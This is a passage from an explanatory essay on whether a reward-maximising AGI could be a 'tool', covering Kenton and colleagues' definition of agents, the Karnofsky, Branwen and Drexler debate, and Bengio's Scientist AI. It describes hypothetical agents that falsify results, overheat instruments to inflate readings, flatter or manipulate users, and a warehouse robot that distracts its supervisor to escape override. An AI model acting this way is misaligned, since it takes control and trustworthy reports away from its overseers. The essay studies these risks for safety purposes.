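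Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind when he made all of these statements except the one in October. He stepped down in August 2026, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). He is now the laboratory's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (*Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, Free Press Journal, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who co-wrote the 2013 Atari paper, now runs the laboratory, so the recommendation to build tools first is the view of an influential founder who no longer manages the work.

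### Four meanings of "tool"

Someone who calls a system a tool may mean any of four things:

1. People made it for human purposes.
2. It does what its user directs.
3. It has no inner life, meaning that it doesn't experience anything.
4. It doesn't act on its own.

A hammer is a tool in all these senses, so people rarely need to distinguish them. A reward-maximising agent can be made for human purposes, follow its user's directions and lack an inner life, but it necessarily acts on its own.

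Being made for human purposes is the easiest condition to meet and guarantees the least. A company might build a research agent to cure diseases, and that would remain its purpose even if a badly chosen reward led the agent to falsify its results. An AI would fail this condition only if its developer built it for its own sake, perhaps in the spirit of Sutton's hopes for a successor to humanity.

Following a user's directions is a more demanding condition. A driver controls a car's movements, whereas the user of an RL agent influences what counts as success and the agent chooses its own actions. Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward is meant to give users this kind of control, though it has the weaknesses Byrnes pointed out.

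Nothing in reinforcement learning requires consciousness. When DQN won a point at Pong, its learning rule added 1 to a sum, and the arithmetic would have been the same whether or not the program felt anything. It is hard to confirm that a system isn't conscious, however, because there is no agreed test for consciousness. Hassabis believes that current systems are not conscious and acknowledges that others disagree. Whether an agent is conscious also has little to do with safety, because an agent that felt no fear could still resist being switched off if it earned more reward by staying on.

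Agents act by definition, even when designers restrict them. Designers can limit the actions available to an agent. DQN could only move a simulated joystick, while an assistant with access to a bank account can do much more. Designers can also limit what an agent learns to plan for, as MONA does.

At Stanford, Hassabis contrasted tools with entities that seem conscious, so he meant systems without an inner life. In *Daedalus* he contrasted tools with collaborators and left the conjectures to people, so he meant systems that people direct. He also told TIME that AI was about to become more agent-based, so he can't have meant systems that never act on their own. He didn't say or imply in any of these statements that AGI won't be an agent.

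### How to tell an agent from other systems

The DeepMind paper *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes agents from tools by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with a probability of 90%, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and slides the opposite way 25% of the time. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

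choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If the ice got so bad that the mouse slid the wrong way 75% of the time, the two figures would change places, and a mouse that had learned this would set off to the left, away from the likely position of the cheese. The mouse's choice depends on its consequences, whereas a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

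A thermostat is a less obvious case. If somebody replaced the heater it controls with a cooler, it would still switch the device on when the room was cold, making the room colder, so on its own it isn't an agent. But its designers would have wired it the other way round if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they count the RL training process as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces. If somebody swapped left and right on the joystick after DQN had finished training, its fixed policy would keep pushing the wrong way, but with further training DQN would learn to push the other way.

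The definition can also apply to a system that predicts protein structures, such as AlphaFold, which takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and returns a three-dimensional shape. Hassabis says in *Daedalus* that an average protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, and that AlphaFold learned enough about the patterns to search only a tiny fraction of those shapes. If biologists began to use its predictions to make poisons instead of medicines, AlphaFold would still return the same shapes, and so would a new copy trained on the same laboratory measurements.

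However, Kenton and colleagues also classify a reward-predicting component in an RL system as an agent whose objective is accuracy. By the same reasoning, AlphaFold and its training together form an agent in a narrow sense, since scoring its predictions differently would have changed them. But the score depends only on how well the predictions match the measured shapes, so training never adjusts AlphaFold to what people do with its answers.

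An agent of the kind Silver and Sutton describe would adapt much more widely. For example, a laboratory robot that tests battery materials might earn reward for the storage capacity it measures and never stop learning. It would learn to leave out an additive that used to help but had begun to do harm. It could also learn to overheat the measuring instrument if overheating began to raise the readings.

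| System | Adapts while in use? | Adapts if its design or training is included? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, because its designers would wire it differently |
| Protein-structure predictor | No | Only to how its predictions are scored |
| RL policy fixed after training | Generally not | Yes |
| Science agent that keeps learning | Yes | Yes |

The classification depends partly on what the person making it includes in their model of the system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the same component may count as making a decision in one model and not in another. Their proofs also assume that an agent responds to every change in the best possible way, which real systems don't do. The definition is therefore most useful for asking whether a system adapts to one particular effect of its actions.

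If a tool is supposed to follow its user, its effects on the user are the ones that matter. Kenton and colleagues re-examine an earlier proposal for stopping recommendation systems from pushing people towards extreme opinions. It would reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. This protection may fail if developers build the model from records of how people reacted to past recommendations. When people become easier to influence, the records change, which changes the model and then the recommendations. The system therefore adapts to its influence over people, even though it is never rewarded for a real click. An assistant that learns from its user's reports of satisfaction could adapt in a similar way, because its own behaviour affects those reports.

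They also consider an agent whose actions a person can override, and show that its best policy generally depends on how the overriding works. For example, suppose a warehouse robot can earn 10 by taking a shortcut or 7 by going the long way round. A supervisor stops it on half of its trips through the shortcut, and it then earns nothing:

shortcut: 0.5 × 10 = 5

long way: 7

The robot learns to go the long way, as the supervisor wants. But suppose it could also distract the supervisor, for a penalty of 1, so that only a tenth of the trips ended early. The shortcut would then be worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and the best policy would be to distract the supervisor and take the shortcut. The robot responds to supervision in both cases, but the supervisor is in control only in the first.

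### The debate over tool AI

The argument about whether powerful AI should be a tool or an agent is older than most of DeepMind's results. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised it in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. His model for a tool was Google Maps, which shows the user a good route but leaves them to decide whether to follow it. A much more intelligent system could similarly calculate which action best served a chosen aim, then present that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives. An agent would also carry out the action. Karnofsky thought that the institute had neglected this difference and that a tool would be much safer.

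The comparison with Google Maps works because drivers can judge a route. Few people could judge a plan with thousands of steps for reorganising a power grid, and someone who approves a plan without understanding it has little real control. Displaying advice can also be an action. If developers reward a system whenever the user accepts its advice, the system may learn to give persuasive advice instead of correct advice.

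Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents even if the tools were safer, partly for economic reasons. If an assistant made 1,000 small decisions a day and a person needed 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all would take more than eight hours a day. A competitor that let its assistant act unchecked would save that time.

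Branwen also argued that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. AlphaZero supports this, since it produced better games to learn from as it improved. AlphaFold is a counterexample, because it succeeded with a fixed collection of structures, without choosing any experiments. Agents probably have the greatest advantage where the necessary data don't exist yet or a task has many steps.

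The economic part of Branwen's prediction has held up well. Companies sell agents because customers want work done, and Hassabis told Axios that agents were "really happening now". At Stanford he described competition between laboratories as a prisoners' dilemma, in which a company that takes longer to make a product safe gives its rivals an advantage. A company that keeps a person in charge of each step faces the same disadvantage.

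Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, questioned in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) whether general intelligence has to belong to a single agent. Drexler proposed that it could consist of many services, such as translating a text or designing a bridge, each with a limited task and budget and an end point. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could learn to do anything without any one system pursuing a long-term goal of its own. Drexler argued, as Turner later did, that developers could train the services with RL without making them seek reward.

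Hassabis would have preferred a history of AI somewhat like this. He said at Stanford that, ideally, researchers would have built AGI slowly in a shared facility like the physics laboratory CERN. It might have taken ten years longer, but in the meantime they would have turned parts of the work into specialised systems like AlphaFold, so that nobody had to wait for the benefits. Unlike Drexler, he still wanted to build AGI eventually.

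It is less clear that services would remain separate. A customer who wants a company run, or an illness managed for years, has to connect many services and decide what each should do next. If software makes those decisions, the combination may adapt to its effects on the world as a single agent would. The societies of agents that Bratton and colleagues expect are even further from Drexler's idea, because their members are already agents.

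### Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI"

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants developers to build powerful AI that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the degree of agency helps to distinguish a useful tool from a dangerous competitor. Michael Cohen had earlier co-written the argument that advanced agents would try to take control of their reward.

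Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A language model that has only learned to predict text has no such preference, but developers usually give it goals in later training. They claim that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger.

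Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and could affect the world only by answering questions. The first of its two parts is a world model, here a set of possible explanations for the available data, each with a probability. Simpler explanations get more weight, as simpler environments do in Legg and Hutter's measure. The second part takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over all the explanations.

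The averaging matters for safety. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well, and a new combination of drugs is safe according to one and fatal according to the other. Scientist AI should assign a 50% chance of death. A network trained in the usual way might settle on one explanation by accident and predict with high confidence that the drugs are safe.

A system that only makes predictions can still influence what it predicts. A published election forecast may change how people vote, so a system could be accurate by choosing a forecast that leads people to vote the way it predicts. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. They also want each question to have exactly one correct probability, so that the system cannot choose an answer for its effects, and they want it to keep no memory between questions.

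Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system could do science without being an agent. It would suggest the experiments likely to reveal most about which explanation is right, and people would carry them out. If two theories are equally probable, an experiment for which they predict opposite results provides one bit of information, enough to decide between them, while one for which they predict the same result provides none. Because the system is not rewarded for a high reading, it has no reason to overheat an instrument as the battery robot did. They add that the designers must still rule out experiments that tamper with the source of the information.

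Nobody has shown that the method works on a large scale. Its techniques for assigning probabilities to explanations have so far dealt with short theories in specialised subjects, using much smaller networks than leading AI models do. Scientist AI would also be easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, have a program carry out that action, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that even asking for plans could bring back some of the dangers of reward maximisation. They propose that a second copy of the system estimate the harm from each answer and withhold the dangerous ones, with laws against misuse as an additional safeguard.

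Scientist AI is close to what Karnofsky had in mind, but Bengio and colleagues explain in more detail how to keep such a system from having goals. Branwen's objection also applies to it, since a laboratory that waits for people to run every experiment will be slower than one run by agents. The second copy could help with this problem, because Bengio and colleagues also intend it to check the actions of agents that other developers build anyway.

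### Whether a reward-maximising AGI could be a tool

A defender of Hassabis can point out that reward may shape a system in training and have no role afterwards. Google fixes Gemini's network before releasing it, and users then tell it what to do. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a fixed policy generally isn't an agent. This argument is weaker when a model keeps a record of its own actions, because the model can then notice that a step has failed and try something else. But it normally adapts this way only within a task, and the user chooses the next task.

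People can also direct something that acts on its own. A driverless taxi decides when to brake and which lane to use, but it is still the passenger's tool, because the passenger chooses the destination and can end the trip. Hassabis told Perrigo that people might similarly manage a set of agents, deciding what to investigate and why while the agents do the background research. An AGI could be an agent and still be made for human purposes, directed by its users and without an inner life. Hassabis never said that AGI would not act, so his claim that it will be a tool is consistent with his laboratory's long interest in RL.

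The difficulty comes from the kind of agent Silver and Sutton want, which would keep learning for years, pursue results over months and find strategies nobody had thought of. Each of these features makes the agent more capable but also reduces the user's control over it.

General intelligence adds to the problem. The passenger stays in charge of the taxi partly because the taxi can do so little. It can't persuade the passenger to change destination, and would gain nothing by doing so. An AGI with every human cognitive ability could predict how its user would react to an argument, a selective report or a delay. If its reward depended on those reactions, the user would be part of the environment for it to learn about, like the supervisor in the warehouse.

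This means that nobody can make such an AGI follow its users just by deciding to build it as a tool. Developers would have to solve the problem of control, which Hassabis himself calls extremely difficult. The cheating in Gray Swan's tests shows that they haven't fully solved it even for much weaker systems. This doesn't prove that the AGI would turn against its users. If Turner is right, it may not pursue reward at all, and developers may find better rewards or better ways to supervise it.

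The argument therefore supports Hassabis's claim for agents with narrow tasks and fixed policies, but the claim remains unresolved for an AGI that never stops learning. Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests one way to gather evidence. Developers could train copies of an assistant with two kinds of simulated user, differing only in whether flattery makes them report more satisfaction. If the assistant learned to flatter only the users who responded to flattery, it would be adapting to its influence over them, and their reports would be a poor way to keep it under their direction.
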